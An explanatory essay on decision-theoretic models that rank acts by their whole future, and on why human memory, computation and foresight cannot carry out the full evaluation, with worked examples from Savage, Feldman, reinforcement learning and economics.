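# Preference models that weigh the whole future, and the limits of human foresight

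## What it means to rank acts by their whole future

Decision theory studies how a person's choices fit with their beliefs and desires. Its standard models, like much of economics, moral philosophy and machine learning, describe a person choosing among several possible acts. Each act could lead to different courses of events, and the person ranks the acts by how good and how probable those courses of events are. A full-consequence model ranks each act by the value of the entire futures it could bring about, weighted by their probability. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), the source of the version most philosophers now learn first, presents the theory as an account of a "highly idealized person". How useful this idealisation is for people who cannot see far ahead has long been disputed.

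### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of the theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are the acts. Rain and no rain are the states, which are conditions outside the walker's control that affect the result. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state. The walker may end up dry but burdened with the umbrella, wet, or dry with both hands free. A preference is a comparison in which the agent considers one option more desirable than another. A utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent, whose values need not be selfish.

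The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states, of each state's probability times the utility of the outcome the act would have there:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the walker gives utility 5 to being dry and encumbered, 0 to being wet and 10 to being dry and free. Taking the umbrella gives utility 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

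The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still like being dry and free best and being wet least, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So the theory needs a way to measure how far apart two outcomes are in utility, and this is usually done by asking about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

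John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this method into a theorem in 1944. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete (the agent can compare any two), transitive (whoever likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A) and meet a few further conditions, then utilities can be assigned so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes a disagreement among philosophers about what these utilities are. Some think that preferences only help us discover a person's utilities, and others think that preferences define them. On the second view, a person whose preferences meet all the conditions can be called an expected-utility maximiser even if they never calculate expected utilities.

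### Why outcomes grow into histories

How acts rank can depend on what the descriptions of their outcomes include. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat has an even chance of being seaworthy. A year aboard is worth 200 if it is and 20 if storms damage it, and a year at home is worth 100 either way, so the boat has the higher expected utility, 110 to 100. But these values leave out money, and Thoma also cares about having enough for the year. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a year on a seaworthy boat is worth 200 with enough money and 50 without, and that the two are equally likely. The good outcome then averages 125. Even if money makes no difference aboard a damaged boat, the boat's expected utility drops to 72.5, and staying at home is better.

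Thoma reports a test that the philosopher James Joyce based on this kind of reversal. The description of an outcome is incomplete if the presence or absence of any circumstance would make the agent strictly prefer one version of the outcome to another. Richard Jeffrey, who built the main rival to Savage's theory, went further and included the act and the state in the outcome itself.

By the same test, outcomes must extend forward in time, since most people care about what happens next year as well as tonight. Savage's best-known example concerns a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If the sixth egg ruins the omelette, the cook has to make a new decision about breakfast. Savage included this later decision in the first act, so that one of the options becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", and a chain of decisions becomes a single choice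 among plans. By Joyce's test, the outcome of such a plan must include the breakfast, anything the breakfast leads to that the cook cares about, and so on. This process ends in a history, which is a complete course of events from now on, including all later acts and outcomes. A history will usually contain much that the agent is indifferent to, but Savage thought that in principle a larger description does no harm, whereas a smaller one may omit something that would have changed the ranking.

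Describing outcomes too finely can leave the theory unable to count any pattern of choice as inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity. But a defender can remove the circle by redescribing the first a as "a when the alternative is b" and the second as "a when the alternative is c". If that move is always allowed, no pattern of choice is ever inconsistent. John Broome answered that it is irrational to care about certain differences, so the two versions of a must rank equally and the circle returns. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the formula for expected utility does not supply.

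### Preference as an all-in judgement

People use the word "preference" more loosely than this in everyday talk, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four senses. The word can refer to what someone enjoys more, what someone judges better, the favouring of one group over another (as in "racial preferences") or what someone picks when a waiter asks. Hausman thinks economists mostly use it, and ought to use it, to mean a judgement about what is better. Such judgements may be partial or total. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might object to state health care on ideological grounds and yet see political advantage in strengthening the National Health Service. Both are partial evaluations. To reach a total comparative evaluation, she would have to settle the conflict and rank the policies by every consideration she judged relevant.

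The argument for reading economists this way starts from their models, in which an agent's preference ranking is supposed to determine the choice, given the agent's beliefs and the limits on what the agent can do. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, concludes that the ranking has to include every factor the agent takes to influence the choice. If Thatcher's ranking left out a promise to a friend, the promise could lead her to choose something other than her top-ranked option, and the ranking would no longer determine what she did.

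Erik Angner rejects this account in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018). He denies both that economists use it and that they would be right to, and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. Others identify preference with actual or possible choice. Completeness then follows almost automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers agree with Hausman at least that preference is a judgement that explains choice. If so, it is an open question whether anyone has judgements about every pair of options.

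A total evaluation in Hausman's sense covers what the agent judges relevant. Joyce's test is broader and covers whatever would affect the agent's preference, including things the agent has never considered. A sailor who has not thought about money may have a ranking of boat and home that is total by Hausman's definition but incomplete by Joyce's. The strict form of the full-consequence model requires a ranking that is complete by Joyce's test.

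### The step-by-step version

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and feedback, has its own form of the model, and it makes the role of the future easier to see. In the version that Sutton and Barto give in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and passes into a new state. "State" here means the agent's present situation, where in the umbrella example it meant the weather. A reward is a single number, the value gained at that step. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with a discount:

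G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Discounting means giving a later reward less weight than an equal earlier one, and the lower γ is, the faster the weight falls. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Discounting is also useful mathematically, because an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite in a task without an end. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

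Everything after the first reward in that sum is itself a discounted return, starting one step later. So the agent can split the value of an action in two:

value of an action = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The value function estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward still to come from that state, discounted where γ is below 1. This value depends on how the agent will act later.

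Suppose a worker has three months to plan. In the first month she can work, for a reward of 4, or train, for a reward of −2. If she works, she keeps the same job at 4 a month. If she trains, she can spend the last two months either in casual jobs at 5 a month or in an apprenticeship that brings 2 in the second month and 14 in the third. She therefore has three possible histories.

| History | Rewards | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
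|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 10.84 | 7 |
| Train, then casual jobs | −2, 5, 5 | 8 | 6.55 | 1.75 |
| Train, then apprenticeship | −2, 2, 14 | 14 | 11.14 | 2.5 |

Without discounting, the worker can reason backwards. Once trained, she can get 10 from casual jobs or 16 from the apprenticeship, so being trained is worth 16 and training now is worth −2 + 16 = 14. Working is worth 12, so training is better, but only because she will go on to take the apprenticeship. If she were going to take casual jobs instead, training would be worth 8. If the apprenticeship might not come up, and she would then fall back on casual jobs, training is better only if the chance of the apprenticeship is above two in three. If the apprenticeship is certain but she discounts the future, working becomes better once γ falls below about 0.88.

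A worker who already knew that being trained was worth 16 could choose correctly by looking one month ahead. Sutton and Barto emphasize that, with the right value function, the action that looks best after one step is also best in the long run. But calculating that function requires working through the later months, and they compare solving the problem exactly to an exhaustive search of all the possibilities.

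This version is narrower than Savage's in one respect: it requires the value of a history to be a sum of separate rewards, one for each step. Expected utility theory values a whole history, however its parts combine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that rewards which depend only on the present state cannot express some preferences that extend over time. For example, someone may make a promise in January and want to keep it in March. A reward for March can reflect this only if the description of March includes the promise. The state can always include more of the past, but this makes the list of states much longer.

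### Three uses of the model

These models have at least three uses: describing how people choose, saying how they should choose, and inferring what they value from their choices. Buchak calls these the descriptive, normative and interpretive uses. An objection to one use may not apply to the others.

In many settings, the model describes people's choices poorly, and Savage did not expect it to do better. He thought his postulates made a "crude and shallow empirical theory", useful within limits, and wanted them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. Bad predictions do not show that the standard is wrong, just as common mistakes in arithmetic do not show that arithmetic is wrong. Thoma distinguishes two normative uses of the model, judging an act rational because it has the highest expected utility and advising people to deliberate by calculating expected utilities. The judgment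 could be right and the advice bad if most people calculate poorly and do better with simpler rules.

The interpretive use depends more on how people actually think. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey was already using expected utility to infer beliefs from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, assumes, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, that a person approximately maximises a sum of rewards over time. An observer who makes that assumption and sees the worker above turn down training, with the apprenticeship on offer, will conclude that her γ is below 0.88. But she may not have thought about the third month. If people look only a little way ahead, the model describes them poorly and can mislead anyone who uses it to infer their values. Further argument is needed to show what this implies about how people ought to choose.

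Critics of the full-consequence model hold that no one could list, trace, value and compare the futures it covers. Its defenders mostly agree, but they keep the model as a standard for judging choices or as a summary of preferences, neither of which requires anyone to do the calculation. A second group would have people evaluate a simplified world instead of the real one, as Savage did with his small worlds. Others recommend a simpler procedure, such as satisficing, which means taking the first option found that meets a set standard. Proponents of resource rationality argue that good thinking makes the best use of limited time and computation, so a person should look further ahead only while the gain is worth the effort. The choice among these positions depends partly on evidence about how many steps ahead people look, whether an observer can tell limited foresight from impatience, and what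 a short-sighted choice reveals about the chooser's values.

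## Why no person can carry out the full evaluation

To apply the full-consequence model literally, a person would have to list the available acts, trace every future each act could lead to, put a value on each future, and combine the values with probabilities into one number per act. Savage himself thought it absurd to expect anyone to do this for a whole life. Critics go further and hold that nobody could finish even one of these four tasks for an ordinary decision. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues this for each task in turn, using the example of a doctor choosing a drug for one patient.

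### Dr. Jill and the three drugs

Feldman writes about utilitarianism, which in its classic form holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to the best outcome. Critics object that people often cannot tell which act that is. Some utilitarians reply by judging acts by their expected utility instead, which they think a person can work out from the evidence at hand.

A case Feldman borrows from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why the reply is attractive. Dr. Jill is treating a patient, John. Drug B is sure to cure him but has uncomfortable side effects. One of drugs A and C would cure him with no side effects and the other would kill him, but Jill does not know which. Feldman gives a complete cure the value 100, death −100, a cure with side effects 75, and no treatment −50. If A and C are each as likely to cure as to kill, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100)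 = 0. Drug B has an expected utility of 75, so Jill should prescribe it, even though she knows one of the other two would do John more good.

Feldman spells out the procedure that would lead her to this answer:

1. List the available acts.
2. Take one act and list everything that could come of it.
3. Write down the value of each of those outcomes.
4. Write down how probable each outcome is, on the present evidence, if the act is performed.
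5. Multiply each value by its probability.
6. Add up the products to get the act's expected utility.
7. Do the same for every other act.
8. Find the act or acts with the highest total.
9. Perform one of them.

With four acts and six possible outcomes between them, Jill could do all this in a minute or two.

### The same decision with every drug included

A real doctor has more than four options. Feldman found a website that listed at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States. Jill could prescribe any of them, in various doses, or several together. Feldman estimates that she has well over a million alternatives, which is very cautious because 24,000 drugs make about 288 million pairs and 2.3 trillion sets of three, without counting doses. So Jill cannot complete step 1.

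Most of these prescriptions would be foolish, and Feldman lets Jill restrict the list to the few hundred that stand out. In step 2, she must identify the possible outcomes of each. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might turn out, or a history in the terms of the full-consequence model. For a single drug, there are at least thousands of histories that Jill could not rule out, and perhaps infinitely many. She might again keep only the ones that stand out, though Feldman wonders how she would know which those are.

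Step 3 requires a number for each history. Feldman imagines one in which John loses his aspirin, takes a different painkiller, sleeps badly, feels much better in the morning and conceives a child with his wife. The child grows up to be as bad as Hitler and sends millions of people to camps, including one man who would otherwise have become even worse. Jill has no idea what value to give this history. If the value is objective, she does not know it, and some critics doubt that anyone could compute it even in principle. If the value is only how good she now thinks the history would be, Feldman answers that no such number exists, because she has never formed an opinion about it. Models of preference concern the agent's own values, so the subjective version is the one that matters for them. If Feldman is right about that version, Jill's preferences are not complete in the sense that von Neumann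 and Morgenstern's theorem requires, at least if preferences are judgements she has already made.

Probabilities raise the same difficulty. Jill's evidence may support some exact probability for each history, but she could not say what it is. If asked for her own estimate instead, she would usually have to reply, "I never thought of that." Her estimates for all the outcomes of one act would also have to add up to 1, which is easy to get wrong. Feldman's illustration of this step lists twelve outcomes with their probabilities, followed by "about a thousand more", but the first twelve probabilities already add up to 1.04.

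The remaining steps are arithmetic. Feldman thinks Jill's patient would be "dead and buried" before she finished, and he is right if she works by hand. At ten seconds for each multiplication, an act with a thousand outcomes would take her nearly three hours, and a million such acts would take more than three centuries. But this is the least serious of his complaints, because a computer would do the same billion multiplications in seconds. The computer could not supply Jill's values, and it would need her evidence to work out the probabilities.

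### Is expected utility harder to find than actual utility?

Feldman concludes that utilitarians who move to expected utility make their problem worse. To find the act with the highest actual utility, Jill would need to know the one future that would follow from each act and how good it would be. To find the act with the highest expected utility, she would need to know every future that might follow from each act, along with the value and probability of each future. He calls the task "daunting" for actual utility and "double-daunting" for expected utility.

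Feldman is right about how many items Jill needs, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. Jill could never discover by thinking alone whether A or C is the fatal drug, because her evidence does not settle it. Expected utilities depend on her evidence and on values, so in principle she could calculate them without learning anything new about the drugs. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies defended a related rule, arguing that it uses only materials accessible to an ordinary mind. Feldman replies that anyone can find a chisel, a hammer and a block of stone, but few people could carve Michelangelo's *David* with them. Moving to expected utility therefore removes the need for information Jill lacks, but requires far more calculation. This helps in the three-drug case, where she cannot use the advice to choose whichever drug is actually best. With millions of acts and thousands of outcomes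 for each, she cannot follow either kind of advice.

Defenders of expected utility can say that rough estimates are good enough. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart wrote that if we lack precise methods, "our imprecise methods must just serve their turn". Feldman answers that a believer in actual utility may guess too, so this gives expected utility no advantage. Elizabeth Harman suggested to him that people might see which option has the highest expected utility without calculating. Feldman doubts that anyone but a mathematical savant could do this with long lists of numbers. He agrees that a doctor with a few treatments to compare, published success rates and several days to spare might sensibly do the sums, but he thinks such cases are rare.

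### How quickly futures multiply

Jill makes only one choice, but when one choice leads to another, the possibilities multiply. A decision tree is a diagram that starts from the present and branches at each later choice or chance event, so each path through it is a possible course of events. Suppose someone has ten options every hour and is awake for 16 hours. There are 10 paths through the first hour, 100 through the first two, and 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion, through the whole day. A machine that examined a million paths a second would need about 317 years to examine them all.

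That calculation assumes each act has only one possible result. If each act could turn out in two ways, an hour has 20 branches instead of ten, and the day has about 6.6 × 10²⁰ paths. The number of complete plans grows faster still, because a plan, like the one Savage gave his cook, has to specify what to do after each possible result.

| Hours ahead | Paths, certain results | Paths, two results per act | Complete plans, two results per act |
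|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵⁵ |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 10⁶⁵⁵³⁵ |

The number of possible plans is enormous even when each step has few options. The philosopher John Pollock supposed that a person makes 300 decisions in a week, each with only two options. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports, this gives 2³⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, possible plans, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Pollock's figure excludes contingency plans, such as calling a taxi if the car will not start.

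People ignore most of these branches, usually rightly, but a branch that looks poor at first can turn out to be the best. The worker in the earlier example would lose 2 in the first month by training, so if she dropped every option that began with a loss, she would never find the apprenticeship. *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems* (Diasakos, 2009) contains a tree with the same feature. Of the three initial options, one is worth 5 and another 1, which a person can see by looking one step ahead. The remaining option leads to further choices and chance events, and is worth 11.25 to someone who follows the tree for all four steps. Someone who stops after one step has to guess its value and may settle for 5.

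### Solving the problem backwards

Examining every path is not always necessary. Dynamic programming, a method the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, uses the fact that different paths often lead to the same situation. A person who reaches the station at noon faces the same timetable whether she came by bus or on foot. If nothing else about the morning matters, she needs to work out the best afternoon only once.

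The method starts at the last step. For each state the person could be in then, it finds the best action and records its value. It then moves back one step and uses the recorded values instead of looking further ahead again. The worker with three months to plan could reason backwards in the same way.

If the day with ten options an hour has only 1,000 possible states, the method needs 16 × 1,000 × 10 = 160,000 small calculations. The machine that would take 317 years to examine every path could do them in about a sixth of a second. If any action could lead to any of the 1,000 states, each calculation becomes an average over 1,000 possibilities, and the same machine would still finish in under three minutes.

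But the method works only if the state includes everything about the past that affects what can happen next or how good it would be. Suppose 50 yes-or-no facts matter, such as whether the rent is paid, whether the car works, and whether a friend is offended. These facts can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ states. The machine would need about 5,700 years to compute a full table for the 16 hours. It could skip states that can't be reached from the present, but if most paths lead to different states, dynamic programming saves almost nothing over examining every path.

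Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, and a fact with ten possible values multiplies it by ten. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. This growth is especially troublesome for a model meant to cover everything a person cares about. Tracking ten promises like the one made in January, for example, multiplies the number of states by about a thousand.

Sometimes a person can divide the problem. If the garden and the tax return are independent, a small table of options for each can replace one large table covering both. But in most lives they need time on the same Saturday, and a plan that treats them separately may assign the same hours to both.

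### Cherniak's count

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak found similarly large numbers in a task that looks much simpler, checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. One method is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. Two independent statements give four rows, three give eight, and n give 2ⁿ. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had been running since the Big Bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows, too few to finish the table for 138 statements, which has more than 3 × 10⁴¹.

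There are 2¹⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.4 tredecillion (1.4 × 10⁴²), in which 140 independent beliefs could be true or false together. In its version of this count, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives that figure as the number of pairs of beliefs a person would have to check. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could get through. But checking pairs would not be enough, because beliefs can conflict as a group when no two of them do. For example, any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three: that a shop opens on Monday or Tuesday, that it is shut on Monday, and that it is shut on Tuesday.

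Consistency matters for the full evaluation because probabilities have to respect the logical relations between statements. At least one of the three claims about the shop must be false, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. Giving each claim a probability of 0.9 is therefore a mistake, because the total would be 2.7.

Cherniak's figure assumes that every row is checked, and other methods can be faster. Programs called SAT solvers settle many large practical problems of this kind quickly by exploiting their structure. The general problem, whether some combination of true and false makes a given formula true, is NP-complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Roughly, this means that if a method could solve it in time that grew only as a fixed power of the formula's length, there would be similarly fast methods for every problem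 whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows whether such a method exists.

Many computer scientists used to assume something stronger, the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard version of the problem, must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the combinations that make the formula true. If every combination is equally likely, dividing this count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that the formula is true.

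So the size of a truth table does not prove that the work must be equally large. But the new algorithms are of no practical help to a person with 140 beliefs. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It is still true that no known method is practical for all the problems people face. That is enough for the critics' case, which does not require a proof that every shortcut must fail.

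### Memory and attention

People are far slower than the machines used for these calculations, and they also have trouble keeping a problem in mind. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items, give or take two. Later work by Nelson Cowan suggested a limit nearer four. To compare two acts with three possible outcomes each, a person needs six values and six probabilities, and these twelve numbers are too many on either estimate.

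People partly get around the limit by "chunking", or grouping items into larger units. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, eight words such as "yellow", "dog", "red" and "apples" are easier to remember as four phrases. Cherniak cites an estimate that chess experts recognise about 30,000 board situations, so an expert can take in at a glance what a beginner has to examine piece by piece. But chunking depends on familiar patterns, and a person facing an unusual decision may have none. Writing things down helps with storage, but someone still has to think of what to write.

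Attention is also limited. Nilli Lavie's model treats it as a finite resource and holds that hard tasks use more of it. In vision experiments, people could follow only about four or five moving objects at once. These results make it unlikely that anyone considers thousands of futures side by side, although they do not measure how many a person can consider. Experimenters have studied that question in other ways.

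Long-term memory affects which futures come to mind. Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 facts about an imaginary island and had one group practise ten of them. That group later remembered the practised facts better than the other group did, and the remaining ten worse. Someone who keeps going over a few consequences of a decision may likewise find others harder to recall. Cherniak (1983) complained that philosophers had almost universally idealised the agent's memory and treated forgetting as a matter for teachers and engineers.

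### Calculation, ignorance and unawareness

Jill could not tell A from C even with a better memory and faster calculation, because she lacks a fact that a laboratory test might supply. Expected utility theory can handle this kind of ignorance well, since it lets her give each possibility a probability until she learns more.

In chess, by contrast, both players know the rules and can see the whole board, but neither can work out perfect play. Doing so would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps of computation, according to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The only facts about the game that the players lack are those that follow from what they already know. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme version, an agent who is certain of a complete mathematical description of the universe but uncertain about most of what follows from it.

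Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from a person's certainties. Most people would have to work out whether 1,591 is a prime number. It equals 37 × 43, so the theory requires them to be certain that it is not prime before they have done the calculation. A person choosing among long plans is often in this position. She may know the train times, the prices and her own tastes, and still not have worked out which trip she would like best.

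Unawareness is different again. A doctor who has never heard of a drug has made no judgement about it, not even that it is unlikely to work, and it does not appear on her list. When Jill says that she never thought of some outcome, someone has just described it to her, so she can begin to consider it. In practice she has to produce the list herself. An outcome missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, as if its probability were zero, even if it is the outcome she would care about most. Jill could add an entry for "something I have not thought of" and guess its probability, but she would also have to give it a value, and she cannot tell whether it would be closer to a complete cure or to John's death.

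## The case for keeping the full-consequence model

The full-consequence model may be worth keeping even if Dr. Jill could never finish her calculation. Economists have used it to predict choices that people reach by other means. Reinforcement learning offers a way to store the value of a long future in a single number. Some philosophers use the model only to define which act is right, or what is good for a person.

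### Choosing as if one had calculated

In the 1940s, economists argued about whether firms set their output at the point where one more unit would cost as much as it brought in. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, recounts how Richard Lester asked firm owners how they decided and found little sign of this calculation. Fritz Machlup replied that owners could come close to the right answer by intuition. In 1953, Milton Friedman turned this reply into a general defence of economic models. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic.

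Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knew the relevant formulas and solved them instantly. He does not do this. But Friedman wrote that unless such players could get much the same results in some other way, they "would not in fact be expert billiard players".

Friedman expected a theory of this kind to hold only under some conditions, and he thought a good hypothesis should specify them. A heavy ball dropped from a roof, for example, falls almost as if there were no air, but a feather does not. He also explained why such a theory might hold for firms. A firm that happens to act profitably, even out of habit, grows, while an unprofitable one shrinks or closes, so the survivors tend to behave as if they had calculated what would be profitable.

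This explanation does not easily apply to a person planning her own life. Someone who saves too little for retirement does not go out of business, and she may discover the mistake at 70, when she can't try again. If people choose as if they had worked out the whole future, they must have learned to, from practice or from one another.

Thaler objects that Friedman picked an expert, when economic theory is supposed to cover everyone. Even experts fall short when a problem is hard enough. Every chess game between perfect players would have the same result, but games between grandmasters end in wins for either side and in draws. Economic models usually ignore difficulty and assume that people are as good at deciding how much to save for retirement as at deciding how many eggs to buy.

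Some economists answered that people choose better when more is at stake and when they have a chance to learn. Thaler points out that these two conditions rarely go together. Households learn how much milk to buy because they buy it often and soon notice if it spoils. They buy few cars and fewer houses, and most people get little practice at choosing a career or a spouse.

Even frequent practice may not be enough. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had studied expert intuition from opposing traditions, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that its quality depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is seriously ill before she can explain why, because the illness has early signs and she has seen many sick babies. But experts who forecast political events years ahead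 have done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. A doctor in the early twentieth century often had a hunch that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

### Can people learn to save by trial and error?

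Saving is a good test of Friedman's idea, because the results of spending too much can take decades to appear. The economists Allen and Carroll simulated consumers whose income varied from year to year and who could not borrow. The best possible spending rule for such a person has no simple formula, and economists could calculate it only with fast computers. But a much simpler rule comes very close:

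spending = average income + fraction × (money available − target)

The consumer has to learn only two numbers, the target and the fraction. Someone who knew the best possible rule would make a one-time payment of only about a day's income to avoid switching to the best version of the simple rule. So far this favours Friedman, because people could do nearly as well as someone who calculates perfectly, without doing the calculations themselves.

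Finding the right two numbers was much harder. Each simulated consumer tried 400 versions of the rule, living with each for a number of years, then starting again and averaging the results. Howitt and Özak (2009) report in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior* that a consumer needed about 4 million years of experience to have at least an 85% chance of finding a good version. Spending a little more this year leaves a little less for many years afterwards, and good or bad luck with income easily hides such a small effect.

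Howitt and Özak designed a much faster way to learn. Their consumers evaluate a rule after each period rather than over a lifetime. They compare what a little extra spending was worth in that period with the discounted value of spending the same money, plus interest, one period later. If it would have been worth more later, they had spent too much, and they adjust the two numbers in their rule. In most of the simulations, the average welfare loss compared with the best possible rule fell to around 1% in fewer than 25 periods.

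This answers the claim that learning must take millions of years. But the consumers learn quickly because Howitt and Özak tell them what to compare. Economists derived that comparison from the mathematics of the full problem, and Howitt and Özak acknowledge that the method of adjustment requires some sophistication. Yildizoglu, Senegas and colleagues (2014) studied the same problem and found that neither trial and error nor imitation was enough to produce satisfactory saving. Consumers did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they kept revising. If real people are similar, they must picture some of the future to save sensibly, which the as-if defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

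Friedman's defence is therefore most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they soon see. Even for these choices, the model may not match the person in new situations. If someone tilted the billiard table slightly, a player who really solved equations could adjust at once, while a player who relied on practice would miss. An economist who had watched them play only on level tables could not tell the two apart.

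### One number for the rest of the future

Chess players commonly count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A player who can win a rook for a bishop will usually do so without working out the rest of the game. The numbers summarise how games tend to go for players with more or less material. A value function does this for decisions in general, so the worker needs to look only one month ahead once she knows what being trained is worth.

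Richard Jeffrey's decision theory takes this idea further. It allows a person to assign a value directly to a proposition such as "I train", without first assigning values to all the histories in which it is true. If she does consider the different ways it could be true, her values have to fit together:

value of training = P(apprenticeship, if she trains) × value of training and apprenticeship + P(casual jobs, if she trains) × value of training and casual jobs

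With a two-in-three chance of the apprenticeship, and the returns given earlier, the expected value is ⅔ × 14 + ⅓ × 8 = 12. She could also assign the 12 directly, without calculating it from the two outcomes. In the version of the theory that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, every possibility can be divided further, so there are no complete histories. Feldman's complaint that Jill could not list every history therefore does not apply to this version.

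But values can fit together and still be wrong. Suppose the worker thinks that training followed by the apprenticeship is worth 30 and that training followed by casual jobs is worth 24. Her value for training should then be 28, and if it is, her values satisfy Jeffrey's theory even though they are all 16 too high. The compressed model can guide her well only if her numbers are accurate, so she needs a way to get them right.

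Reinforcement learning programs often get them from experience, by a method called temporal-difference learning. After each step, the program moves its old estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for next state − old estimate)

α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the worker repeats the same three months many times, training and then taking the apprenticeship each time. She does not discount, all her estimates start at zero, and α is 1, so each new figure replaces the old one.

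| Time through | Training in month 1 | Apprenticeship from month 2 | Last month of apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Each attempt carries the third month's reward back by only one month. After one attempt, she would think training was worth −2. She needs three attempts to find its true value of 14, and she has to keep training even though her first two estimates put it far below working, which is worth 12. If luck affected the results, she should adjust her estimates more cautiously. With α at one half, her estimate for training would first exceed 12 on the ninth attempt.

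She could instead add up all the rewards at the end and learn the total in one step. One attempt would be enough if luck played no part, but luck can make a single total badly misleading, which is why Allen and Carroll's consumers had to start again so many times.

Computer programs can get this much repetition. Gerald Tesauro's 1990s backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and one version played about 1.5 million games. This was practical because the rules of backgammon were known and each game was short. People can't repeat their careers that many times, and there is no comparable simulator for a human life.

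People can borrow values from others who have already made the choice. The worker may learn far more about apprenticeships from older colleagues than she could find out alone. But a value depends on the tastes of the person who holds it and on what that person would do next. Being trained is worth 16 to someone who will take the apprenticeship, but only 10 to someone who will take casual jobs. Evolution may also supply some values, such as a liking for sweet food, but a taste that helped people when sugar was scarce can harm them when it is plentiful.

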